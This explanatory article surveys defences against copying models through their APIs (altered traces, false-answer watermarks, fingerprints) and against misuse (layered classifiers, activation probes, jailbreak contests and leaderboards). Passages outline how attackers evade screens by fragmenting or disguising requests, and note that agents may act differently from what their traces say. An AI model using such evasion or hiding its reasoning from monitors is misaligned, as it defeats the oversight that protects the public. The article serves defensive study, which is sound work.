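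An OpenAI chat model rated how natural a sample of the traces was, and the ratings fell by at most 6.2%, compared with 27.2 to 46.8% for Antidistillation Sampling. But a trace can sound natural without being informative, and the rewriting instructions explicitly call for less "surface transparency for non-specialists", a group that includes most of a chatbot's customers. Li and colleagues report no test against a copier who filters or rewrites the traces.

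### What the answers still teach

In several of these experiments, the student does so badly that the copier would be better off not training it. A copier can discover this by giving the student a maths test, and can then discard the traces and keep the answers, which the provider has to leave correct for its customers. Providers face a similar problem when they alter a classifier's probabilities, because the correct labels limit how much protection they can get.

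Correct answers are useful to a copier even without the reasoning behind them. The copier can have its own model attempt each question and use reinforcement learning to reward attempts that reach the teacher's answer, so that the model develops its own reasoning. This training might also repair bad habits the model learned from altered traces. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some defences fail after the copy undergoes further reinforcement learning. The five methods above were mostly tested against copiers who only imitate text, so their results probably overstate the protection against a well-equipped laboratory.

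Testing on maths and multiple-choice questions also makes the defences look stronger, because the answer is just a number or a letter and nearly everything worth learning is in the trace. A coding agent gives its user a working program and the commands it ran to build and test that program. The provider can hide the reasoning behind a code change but not the change itself. In the largest campaign that Anthropic described, MiniMax sought coding and tool use, and hiding traces would have left much of that material visible.

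### What honest readers lose

O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise autonomous agents. A reasoning trace is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and can let a person stop it before it does something destructive. O'Shei concedes that traces are not always reliable, since a model may write one thing and do another. But an imperfect warning is still useful when an agent can delete files or spend money.

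Hiding reasoning traces also deprives outside researchers of material to study. Interconnects notes that some prominent early research on reasoning models used Gemini's visible traces. The provider can still study hidden traces and show them to evaluators it trusts, but others have to rely on its account of what they contain. Anyone can still study open models, though these may not reason in the same way as the strongest closed ones.

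Altering a trace creates a different problem, because the reader doesn't know that anything is missing. For example, an agent might write "I'm not certain this folder is a backup" shortly before deleting the folder. TARS removes expressions of uncertainty first, so the person watching might see a confident plan without that warning, even though the final answer and the teacher's measured accuracy would be unchanged.

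Li and colleagues suggest showing original traces to authorised users and edited ones to everybody else. The American agencies advise altering answers only for suspected copiers, which would also spare most customers. Both policies require the provider to know which users are honest, a problem detection has not solved. Where someone uses the trace to check the model's work, openly withholding it seems better than silently editing it, because a user who sees a labelled summary at least knows to ask for more evidence before relying on it.

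## Recognising a copy after it has been released

Hiding or altering answers doesn't stop every copier, so a provider may also want to recognise copies once they appear. An ownership mark is a trait that copies pick up from the answers of the provider's model. The provider checks for it by sending test queries to a suspect model. A match can support a claim that the suspect model's maker used the provider's answers. The check comes too late to prevent the copying, but the risk of exposure may deter some copiers.

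### Why a planted mark may not reach the copy

Researchers designed the first watermarks to identify a model copied from a stolen weights file. Some methods write a hidden message into the weights. Others train the model on a small "trigger set" of odd inputs with deliberately wrong labels, such as a chest X-ray labelled "lynx". Anyone who copies the file also copies the hidden message or the trained behaviour.

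A copier who uses the API trains new weights, so the copy doesn't contain the message hidden in the original weights. The trigger set fails because the copy learns only from the answers the copier collects, and a copier who sends 60,000 ordinary photographs will probably never send the X-ray in the trigger set. *DynaMarks* (2022) cites earlier work that found this to be a fundamental limitation of marks based on outlier inputs. To survive copying, a mark has to be in the answers the copier collects.

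### False answers as a mark

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) plants the mark by giving every client a few false answers. It uses a secret key to compute a hash of each image a client sends. The hash is a 256-bit number that looks random to anyone without the key. If the first 128 bits, read as a number, fall in, for example, the lowest 0.4% of the possible range, DAWN returns a false answer. It produces this answer by shuffling the highest class probabilities, using the other 128 bits to set the order. The result depends only on the key, the image and the model, so a copier can't expose the false answers by sending the same image from two accounts.

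A large network can memorise isolated errors, so the copy learns them as well as the correct answers. When fewer than 0.5% of answers were falsified, KnockoffNet copies of three classifiers repeated 94 to 100% of the false answers. Copies made with Juuti and colleagues' attack repeated 71 to 100%.

DAWN doesn't distinguish attackers from honest clients, so at the highest rate in these tests, a clinic that sends 160 photographs a week would get a false answer about every ten days. AMAO falsifies answers only for flagged clients and keeps a separate list of the false answers each one received. It later tests a suspect model against every list and counts the model as a copy if the share of matches on any list exceeds a threshold. Jiang and colleagues report that copies matched most of the stored answers, while models trained without false answers matched almost none.

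The low match rate for other models makes sense because AMAO returns the class to which the target model assigns the lowest probability. DAWN's shuffle, however, can turn "cat" into "lynx", a mistake that an unrelated model might also make.

*DynaMarks* notes that DAWN is weak against someone who sends several similar images when only one of them gets a false label. Szyller and colleagues address this by hashing a coarse summary of the image, which small changes seldom alter. In their test on digits, this kept over 85% of the false answers consistent under small changes, but they left the step out of their other experiments.

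### How many matches are enough

Suppose the provider has stored $m$ false answers, and an unrelated model matches each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it matches at least $k$ of them by luck is

$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{i=k}^{m} \binom{m}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{m-i}$$

With $m=20$, $p=0.1$ and $k=10$, this probability is about 1 in 140,000. Even at that rate, a provider that tested a thousand clients' lists against a thousand suspect models would run a million tests, and about seven would succeed by luck. The table compares three rules, including how often each would catch a copy that repeats 70% of the false answers.

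| Stored answers | Matches required | Chance that an unrelated model passes one test | Lucky passes expected in a million tests | Copies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 in 140,000 | 7 | 98% |
| 20 | 15 | 1 in 105 billion | 0.00001 | 42% |
| 60 | 30 | 1 in 180 trillion | Practically none | Over 99.9% |

Requiring more matches from the same list stops models from passing by luck but also misses most copies. Storing more answers solves both problems. Szyller and colleagues allow for a million clients and want the chance of any model passing by luck to stay below $2^{-64}$. If half the answers must match, a classifier with ten classes needs 109 stored answers per client, while one with 256 classes needs only 27 because each answer is less likely to match by chance.

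Short lists are risky because an unrelated model can pass by chance. AMAO's published procedure sets no minimum length, and a newly flagged client may have only a few stored answers. With three answers, a threshold of one half and $p=0.1$, an unrelated model passes 2.8% of the time. It would have a 94% chance of passing at least one of 100 such lists. AMAO's unlikely labels should make $p$ much smaller than that, but it would still be safer for the provider to ignore very short lists.

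Spreading the queries over many accounts produces such lists. If 0.5% of answers were false, an account with 670 exchanges, the average in the campaigns Anthropic described, would collect about three false answers. Szyller and colleagues calculate that DAWN could cover 35 colluding accounts on one classifier while falsifying less than 1% of answers, but large campaigns use thousands of accounts. The provider would have to link the accounts and then test their combined list.

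The formula also assumes independence. Separately trained models tend to misclassify the same ambiguous images, so their mistakes can match at a rate above $p = 1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Measuring $p$ on models that certainly didn't learn from the target is safer.

### Marks tied to the model's ordinary work

An entangled watermark, a method from 2021, is meant to carry over into a copy without the API giving any false answers. As Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, the provider takes training images from one class, adds a small pattern and labels them as another class. An extra term in the training loss makes the network represent these images with the same internal features as ordinary ones. A copy that learns the ordinary task should then also learn to mislabel the patterned images, and removing this behaviour should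 reduce the copy's normal accuracy. The provider has to add the watermark during training, and it lowers the target model's accuracy somewhat.

Dataset inference identifies a copy by a trait that arises naturally from training. Images that a model trained on tend to lie at different distances from its decision boundary than new images do, and a copy inherits some of this difference. The provider measures how far its own training images and public images lie from the suspect model's decision boundary, then tests whether the two sets of distances differ by more than chance would explain.

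This method leaves the target unchanged, but it requires the provider's training images to be private. A rival's model trained honestly on the same public collection could show the same difference. Jiang and colleagues suggest using dataset inference against attackers who hold the provider's unlabelled training images, a case AMAO handles poorly. A match might then show only that the suspect used the images, not that it learned from the API's answers.

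Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *HoneypotNet*, replace the classifier's last layer with one whose probabilities teach a copy a hidden weakness. They train the new layer by repeating three steps:

1. Train a stand-in copy on the new layer's answers.
2. Find a small square patch that makes the stand-in choose one particular class, whatever image the patch covers part of.
3. Adjust the new layer so that it still answers normally on clean images, but also chooses that class when the patch is present.

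The copier never sees the patch, but after 30 rounds the layer's answers to clean images are enough to pass the weakness on to the copy. To test a suspect model, the provider puts the patch on images from other classes and counts how often the model gives the chosen class. Wang and colleagues suggest treating a rate above 10% as a sign of copying. Across four image collections and five attacks, each with 30,000 queries, copies gave the chosen class for 52 to 93% of the patched images, compared with at most 2% for copies of an undefended model. The test also worked against an attack that used only labels. The copies were about as accurate on clean images as they were without the defence, so their makers would have little reason to suspect anything.

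Wang and colleagues also propose using the patch to sabotage a confirmed copy. That would mostly hurt the copy's users, who may not know where the model came from. The third step trains the provider's own service to respond to the patch, so anyone who learned the pattern could presumably fool the original too.

### Marks in a language model's text

At each step, the usual watermark for text uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The provider then adds a fixed bonus $\delta$ to the logit of every green token. Readers notice little if $\delta$ is small, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than chance would produce.

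A student model trained on this text picks up a weaker version of the same preference. Researchers who showed this in 2024 called watermarked text "radioactive". Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, turn it into a test for distillation. They give the suspect model $n$ pieces of text, each ending in a different short sequence of tokens, and measure the average probability $g$ that its next token is green. If green lists contain a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the chance that an unrelated model scores at least $g$ is at most

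$$e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 50% and the suspect scores 52% on 10,000 pieces of text. The bound is then $e^{-8}$, or about 1 in 3,000. If only half the suspect's training text carried the watermark and it scores 51%, the bound rises to 0.14, and the provider needs 40,000 pieces to get back to 1 in 3,000. Testing that many pieces costs little if the suspect's weights are public, but otherwise the provider has to pay for the queries.

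The fixed bonus is a blunt tool because it favours an absurd green token as much as a natural one. Xu and colleagues use a small proxy model, as Antidistillation Sampling does, and replace the fixed bonus with one proportional to

$$\Delta_t = q_t\big(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L\big), \qquad L = \sum_{s \in S} q_s$$

Here $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for token $t$, $S$ is the green list, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. Suppose the proxy gives "so" 0.6, "thus" 0.399 and "fiber" 0.001, and the last two are green. Then $L$ is 0.4, and the scores are −0.24 for "so", 0.24 for "thus" and 0.0006 for "fiber". These scores make the teacher more likely to choose "thus" and have almost no effect on "fiber".

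On GSM8K, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy, but 0.01 is still weak evidence for a provider that tests dozens of suspects. Testing on more text or using a stronger fingerprint would strengthen the evidence. However, at one strong fingerprint setting, the teacher solved only 52% of the problems, while other researchers measured about 90% for the same teacher without one. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only suspicious traffic, so a wrongly flagged customer would get much worse answers.

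Ma and colleagues plant a message instead of a statistical preference. Their rewriting model inserts an equation of the form "trigger = target" into 10% of the reasoning traces, and the provider later checks whether a suspect model completes the trigger with the target. With 20 test queries, they detected the mark in 99 to 100% of trials on three student models. The green-list watermark was detectable in 88% of trials on one student and in none on the other two, even though it lowered the teacher's accuracy from 88.8% to 71.2%. A third method, which replaces words with synonyms, wrongly flagged an unmarked student in at least 99% of trials.

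Ma and colleagues describe their false-alarm rate as essentially zero. They ran 100 trials for each student, so even if none gave a false alarm, the true rate could be up to 3%. The trials also varied the test prompts but not the innocent model, even though an accusation depends on how other companies' models behave. If the provider hides its reasoning traces, a mark planted in them never reaches the copier.

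### Pruning, fine-tuning and paraphrase

A copier who expects a test can try to remove the mark by pruning the network. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, in the hope of deleting the odd behaviour before the useful behaviour. Szyller and colleagues found that pruning removed DAWN's mark only when it also reduced the copy's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues pruned copies of AMAO-protected models, and the match rate stayed above the copy's ordinary accuracy throughout. HoneypotNet's patch also kept working after Wang and colleagues tried to prune the responsible neurons using 500 or 1,000 clean images.

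Fine-tuning is more effective at removing the mark. With unlimited natural images, Szyller and colleagues could remove DAWN's mark by training the copy further, or by making a copy of the copy, without losing accuracy. Both methods failed when the copier had little data. The mark is therefore least reliable against a company with plenty of data, which is the copier a provider would most want to catch.

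A copier can also make it harder for the copy to memorise false answers during training. For some small networks, standard techniques against overfitting cut the share of false answers that the copy repeats to 20–35% without reducing accuracy much. Szyller and colleagues reply that the provider can accept a lower match rate as evidence, since an innocent model is still unlikely to match 20% of 250 stored answers by luck. For one test with ten classes, the chance of this is about 1 in 600,000. But if a million clients each had a list of 250 answers, one or two of the lists would match an innocent model.

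For text, Ma and colleagues tested their mark against three attacks: deleting the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, paraphrasing the traces with a 2021 tool, and applying a method designed to remove statistical watermarks. The mark survived all three, and each attack made the student worse at maths. They assumed the copier didn't know the planted message, but a strange equation that appears in a tenth of all traces should be easy to find by counting repeated phrases. The copier could then delete only that equation.

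### False claims

Liu and colleagues show that a dishonest provider could falsely accuse a rival of theft, because an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others trained for the same task. For example, the accuser could train its own bird classifier, alter photographs of sparrows until the classifier labels them as herons, and register them as its trigger set. A rival's independently trained classifier would often mislabel the photographs in the same way, which would look like evidence of theft.

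Registering the evidence early doesn't prevent false accusations. Liu and colleagues assume that, before the rival's model exists, the accuser publishes a timestamped cryptographic commitment that fixes the trigger set without revealing it. The attack still works because it requires no knowledge of that model. It succeeded against all five schemes they tested, including DAWN, entangled watermarks and dataset inference, and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports a similar weakness in three methods that fingerprint a finished model. After the attack, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as reused ones did, or closer.

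A judge can make false claims harder by raising the number of matches required. If the judge sets the threshold at the lowest score among known copies, few innocent models will reach it, but a copier can escape by weakening the mark only slightly. If the threshold is the highest score among unrelated models, a copier must weaken the mark further, but an innocent model is more likely to be accused. Liu and colleagues consider an average of the two groups the most sensible choice in practice.

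DAWN also doesn't stop an accuser from inventing queries and claiming that a client sent them. An independent party could prevent this by recording queries and answers as they pass through the API, but it would then hold a record of every customer's requests.

### What a match can prove in a dispute

The provider can test only a model that it can query. Szyller and colleagues leave out copiers who keep their copy private. A company that uses a copy only internally, or only to produce training data for another model, may never expose it to a test. The owner of a public copy can store the queries used to make it and refuse to answer any that are repeated. Szyller and colleagues add noise to the test images so that an exact lookup fails and the owner has to compare each query with every stored query.

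Even a convincing match doesn't show who obtained the answers from the API. If a stranger trains on answers that a benchmark tester published, the stranger's model carries the mark, but DAWN's records identify the tester. A language model can also absorb marked text that customers have posted online, without its maker using the API. To find out who obtained the answers, the provider would also need account records, which may identify only a reseller.

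The provider then needs someone who can act on the proof. A contract may bind the client who opened the account but not a company that bought the transcripts from that client. Zhao and colleagues list intellectual property among the barely explored questions about model extraction. The companies accused over the 2025 and 2026 campaigns are in a different country from their accusers, so a provider that won in court at home might still struggle to have a copy withdrawn.

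## Blocking harmful use of the model itself

Because a single answer can do serious harm, a defence against misuse has to be much stricter than one against copying. If a screen blocks 95.6% of the 60,000 queries in a KnockoffNet attack, the copier gets about 2,600 answers and probably a poor copy. A person who wants one dangerous answer can keep trying until something gets through. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

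$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 4.4%, this passes one half at 16 attempts and reaches 89% at 50.

Real attempts to misuse a model aren't independent of each other. A screen that stops one wording will usually stop similar ones, but attackers also learn from their failures, and a method that works once may work again. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks worry providers most because a dangerous project usually takes many steps, and the attacker needs help with several of them. A provider therefore has to judge its safeguards mainly by the best attack anyone can find rather than the average one.

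The provider can spot misuse more easily than copying because a request's subject can make it suspicious, as when someone asks for help with a nerve agent. Copying is harder to spot because the maths questions a copier sends look like anyone else's.

### Refusing, screening, replacing and banning

The provider starts by training the model to decline dangerous requests, but this is not enough by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its live service. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often. It also helped most often with legitimate security tasks and with dual-use ones, which are useful to both defenders and attackers.

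Providers therefore add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that check the conversation. When a classifier flags something, the service can refuse, cut off a half-written answer or pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic chose the last option for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected distillation attempts, and the service tells the user about the switch. An honest user who is flagged still gets a fairly good answer and knows why it may be worse.

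A provider can limit $n$, the number of attempts, by acting against accounts. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success and the provider closes an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker has about a 7% chance per account and needs ten accounts to reach a 50% chance. But honest users also get flagged. If a screen wrongly flags 0.05% of queries, someone whose software sends 10,000 queries can expect five flags, so the provider has to consider how many queries an account sends and what they are about.

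Some misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests. Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find such patterns. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system, announced since then, that keeps the data in a business customer's own cloud storage and still allows automated checks.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. They generated the training examples from a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules might allow college chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. A provider that changes its rules can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

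Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased compute by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic paid outsiders to try to break the system, and they found one universal jailbreak.

Later testing showed that attackers could get around the classifiers because neither one could compare the question with the answer. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question.

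These tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested two of them on a set of hard science questions on which Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. One trick reduced the score to 32.3% and the other to 49%. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find other tricks that reduce the model's performance less.

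### Screening with the model's own activations

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the prompt and answer classifiers with one that checks the whole exchange. This used 50% more compute, so they looked for a low-compute way to decide which exchanges needed this check.

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, at every token. These reflect what the model has computed about the text so far. A linear probe is a logistic regression that takes the activations from all layers as its inputs. At each token, it computes a raw score and converts it into a probability of harm. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would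 need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder than running it. Each training label covers a whole conversation, but the probe has to classify a conversation while it is still going on. Two conversations might open with the same innocent chemistry question before one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening, because one of the two conversations is labelled "harmful".

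To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$, and weight the training loss at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

If the averages at three points are −4, −4 and 3, the last gets 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful conversation, training therefore concentrates on the passage that looks harmful and gives little weight to the innocent opening. In a harmless conversation, it concentrates on the worst false alarm, which is important because a single false alarm can cut off the rest of an answer.

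The finished system handles an exchange in four steps:

1. The probe scores the exchange while the model is writing.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. About 94.5% of traffic needs no further check.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, a stronger classifier, made from Claude Haiku 4.5, checks the question and answer together.
4. The system combines the two raw scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

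Suppose a student's question about pesticides gets a score of 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. The combined score is $0.55\times 2 - 0.45\times 3 = -0.25$, which is below the final threshold of zero, so the student gets the answer. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one only triggers a second check. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and classifier together did better than either alone, apparently because they make partly different mistakes.

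The saving follows from simple arithmetic. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of exchanges reaches the second, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

An intermediate version used a small language model as its first stage. This model needed about a third of the second stage's compute and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average compute was therefore $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of that needed to run the second stage on all traffic. A probe that needs almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic reduces this to about 0.055, which matches the reported eightfold saving. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

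### What 198,000 attempts can show

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version of the system to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that worked on more than five of the eight, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Compute, relative to the first row | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
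|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is clear. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system flagged during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is an upper limit on wrongful refusals in that trial. Anthropic incorrectly describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Most of the improvement on the original 0.38% did not come from the probe, since Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

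The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. At the first row's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, so even a system that was no better would show one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also guarded different models, and the questions and prize rules changed between tests. A more encouraging result is that nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of effort, whereas four methods had done so against the older design.

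But the attempts in such a test are not a random sample of future attacks, because an attempt's chance of success depends on who makes it and with what tools. No one found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table during the prize contest either, yet Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the contest later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. The tests also covered only eight questions in one area, and a method that worked on five of them didn't count as high-risk.

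The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. For biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Good screens seem to make jailbreaks much harder to find without ruling them out, and automation may make them easier to find again.

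### Judging how bad a bypass is

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationalities quickly enough. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others with access to the Amazon report could check the claim. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

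The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic was already blocking some requests it believed were probably harmless, to create what it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the screen then reaches only material in that margin. A wider margin affects more honest users. At launch, Fable 5's screens intervened in just under 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session may contain many queries and these screens covered far more subjects, but it shows that broad protection affects many more people.

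By September, Anthropic's cybersecurity screens were intervening around 60% less often per Claude Code session. Part of this drop came from a policy change that allowed users to look for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's biology screens flagged 85% fewer harmless elementary and medical questions than at launch.

The dispute over Amazon's finding showed that providers and governments had no common way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed a five-level scale based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that helped find the Log4Shell flaw before anyone knew of it in 2021 would rate as severe, but the same output today would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that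 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar industry rating in November 2026.

### Independent tests in 2026

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It attacked four models with the same automated toolkit.

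| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested; $24 for cyberattacks alone |

The attacker pays this price once and can reuse the method until the provider blocks it. The estimates also assume an attacker with little skill, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI points out that passing its test doesn't certify a model as secure. An attacker who can't break Fable 5 may use Grok instead, so one provider's strong screens protect the public only if models with weaker screens can't give similar help.

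Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. A success is a single break, which is much less than a universal jailbreak. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 1.4% chance per attempt would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

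The average success rate in Gray Swan's public contest that month also obscures large differences between participants. They succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success, averaging about 133 successes each. A provider serving the general public should worry mainly about that skilled or persistent quarter.

A test that counted only refusals would give the best score to a model that refused everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also measures how often a model answers harmless requests on the same subjects, though it gives refusals more weight. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out cases where the right response depends on context.

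### Giving vetted users more

Context matters most in security and biology work. A tester whom a company hires to break into its own network needs the same help as a criminal hacker, and their requests may be identical. Anthropic meant its screens for Fable 5 to block this kind of work until it had a better way to limit such work to people with a legitimate purpose.

Vetting users gives a provider information that a query lacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards, and organisations must apply for access through a verification programme for either cybersecurity or the life sciences. Vetted users still face some safeguards. In the life-sciences programme for the previous version, members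 got screens designed for professional research, and Anthropic kept its other safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that members must normally accept 30-day data retention for safety monitoring.

The split makes little difference to most users. On a test of scientific work by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. It mainly affects specialists who haven't been able to get access to Mythos. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development, because a weaker model still answered requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only some US organisations could use it, so a researcher in Kenya couldn't, even with a good reason to study a virus.

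Vetting also creates accounts that are worth stealing. An intruder who takes over a vetted security firm's account, or a dishonest employee at the firm, gets more permissive screens without needing a jailbreak. The provider still has to watch vetted accounts, even though their normal work looks like an attack.

### A copy without the safeguards

Copying a model can remove much of this protection, because the provider's screens and account bans don't come with the copy. The probe can't easily be moved to the copy either, because it depends on the original model's activations. A copy can learn to refuse if its training data includes the original's refusals, but the copier can delete those before training. Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it. AISI found that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open protein models, but that fine-tuning might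 undo it.

Anthropic therefore treats distillation as a safety risk. The first half of its argument, that the outside safeguards disappear, is necessarily true because of how distillation works. When Artificial Analysis tests models with public weights, it runs them without outside classifiers for this reason, since a motivated attacker would do the same.

The claim that the dangerous capability carries over to the copy needs evidence, and Anthropic's announcements for Fable 5 and 5.1 don't provide any measurements of it. If the screens work, the copier has collected few dangerous answers, so the danger has to come from general skills. This is quite plausible for cyberattacks, since programming ability includes much of what it takes to find and exploit flaws in software. It is less clear for biological weapons, where particular facts and laboratory experience matter more.

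Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched Fable 5 on Amazon's vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has accused its maker, Moonshot, of copying Claude. This is weak evidence that copying transferred a dangerous skill, because several other models also managed the task and Moonshot could have taught Kimi the skill in other ways. A convincing test would be to train the same open model with and without the copied answers, then compare how much each version helps with dangerous tasks. The loss of safeguards in a copy also matters more when the original's safeguards are expensive to break. Breaking Fable 5's screens would cost thousands of dollars, while FAR.AI could break Grok 4.5's for $58.

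## Complete systems tested from end to end

A few research groups have combined several of these defences into one system and measured the resulting copy of the model. AMAO, by Jiang and colleagues, covers every stage from training to release. RADEP, by Chakraborty and colleagues, follows the same plan, while D-ADD, by Mei and colleagues, joins only two stages. In October 2026, Anthropic described a system that protects its language models in live use.

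### How AMAO's phases support one another

Jiang and colleagues argue that each phase of AMAO makes the next one more effective:

1. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from real images, so a copier needs more queries to find altered images that cross it.
2. A copier who sends more queries gives the detector more evidence.
3. The detector picks out the clients who should get false answers.
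4. The false answers spoil the copy, and the provider keeps a record of them for testing suspect models later.

The link between the first two phases is the weakest. AMAO's suspicion score is a share of queries, not a count, so doubling the number of queries of the same kind doesn't raise it. Extra queries only make the score more precise, and a copier who sends 10,000 from one account has already sent far more than the 50 the provider needs. Extra queries cost the copier money and would help a provider that capped each client's total use, but AMAO doesn't include a cap.

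### One honest query and one copying campaign

Suppose a bank reads cheques with a digit classifier protected by AMAO. When its program sends a clear picture of a 7, the hardened model classifies it with high confidence, so the detector doesn't flag the query and the bank receives "7". The detector may flag a smudged picture, but the bank still gets the model's actual prediction as long as its share of flagged queries stays below the threshold.

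A copier now attacks the same classifier with JBDA-TR, starting from 100 real digits and sending about 10,000 queries in all, as in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Assume that the detector catches 80% of altered images and flags 20% of real ones, and that the client threshold is 0.40. The 100 real digits get true answers and leave the copier's score at about 0.2. Then the altered images begin, and after $n$ of them the expected score is

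$$S = \frac{0.2\times 100 + 0.8\,n}{100+n}$$

This reaches 0.40 when $n$ is 50. After about 150 queries, AMAO starts to falsify one answer in every 16, or about 615 of the remaining 9,850. The copier trains on the false answers along with the correct ones. If a suspicious digit classifier later appears on the market, the provider sends it the 615 stored images and counts how many of the false answers the classifier repeats.

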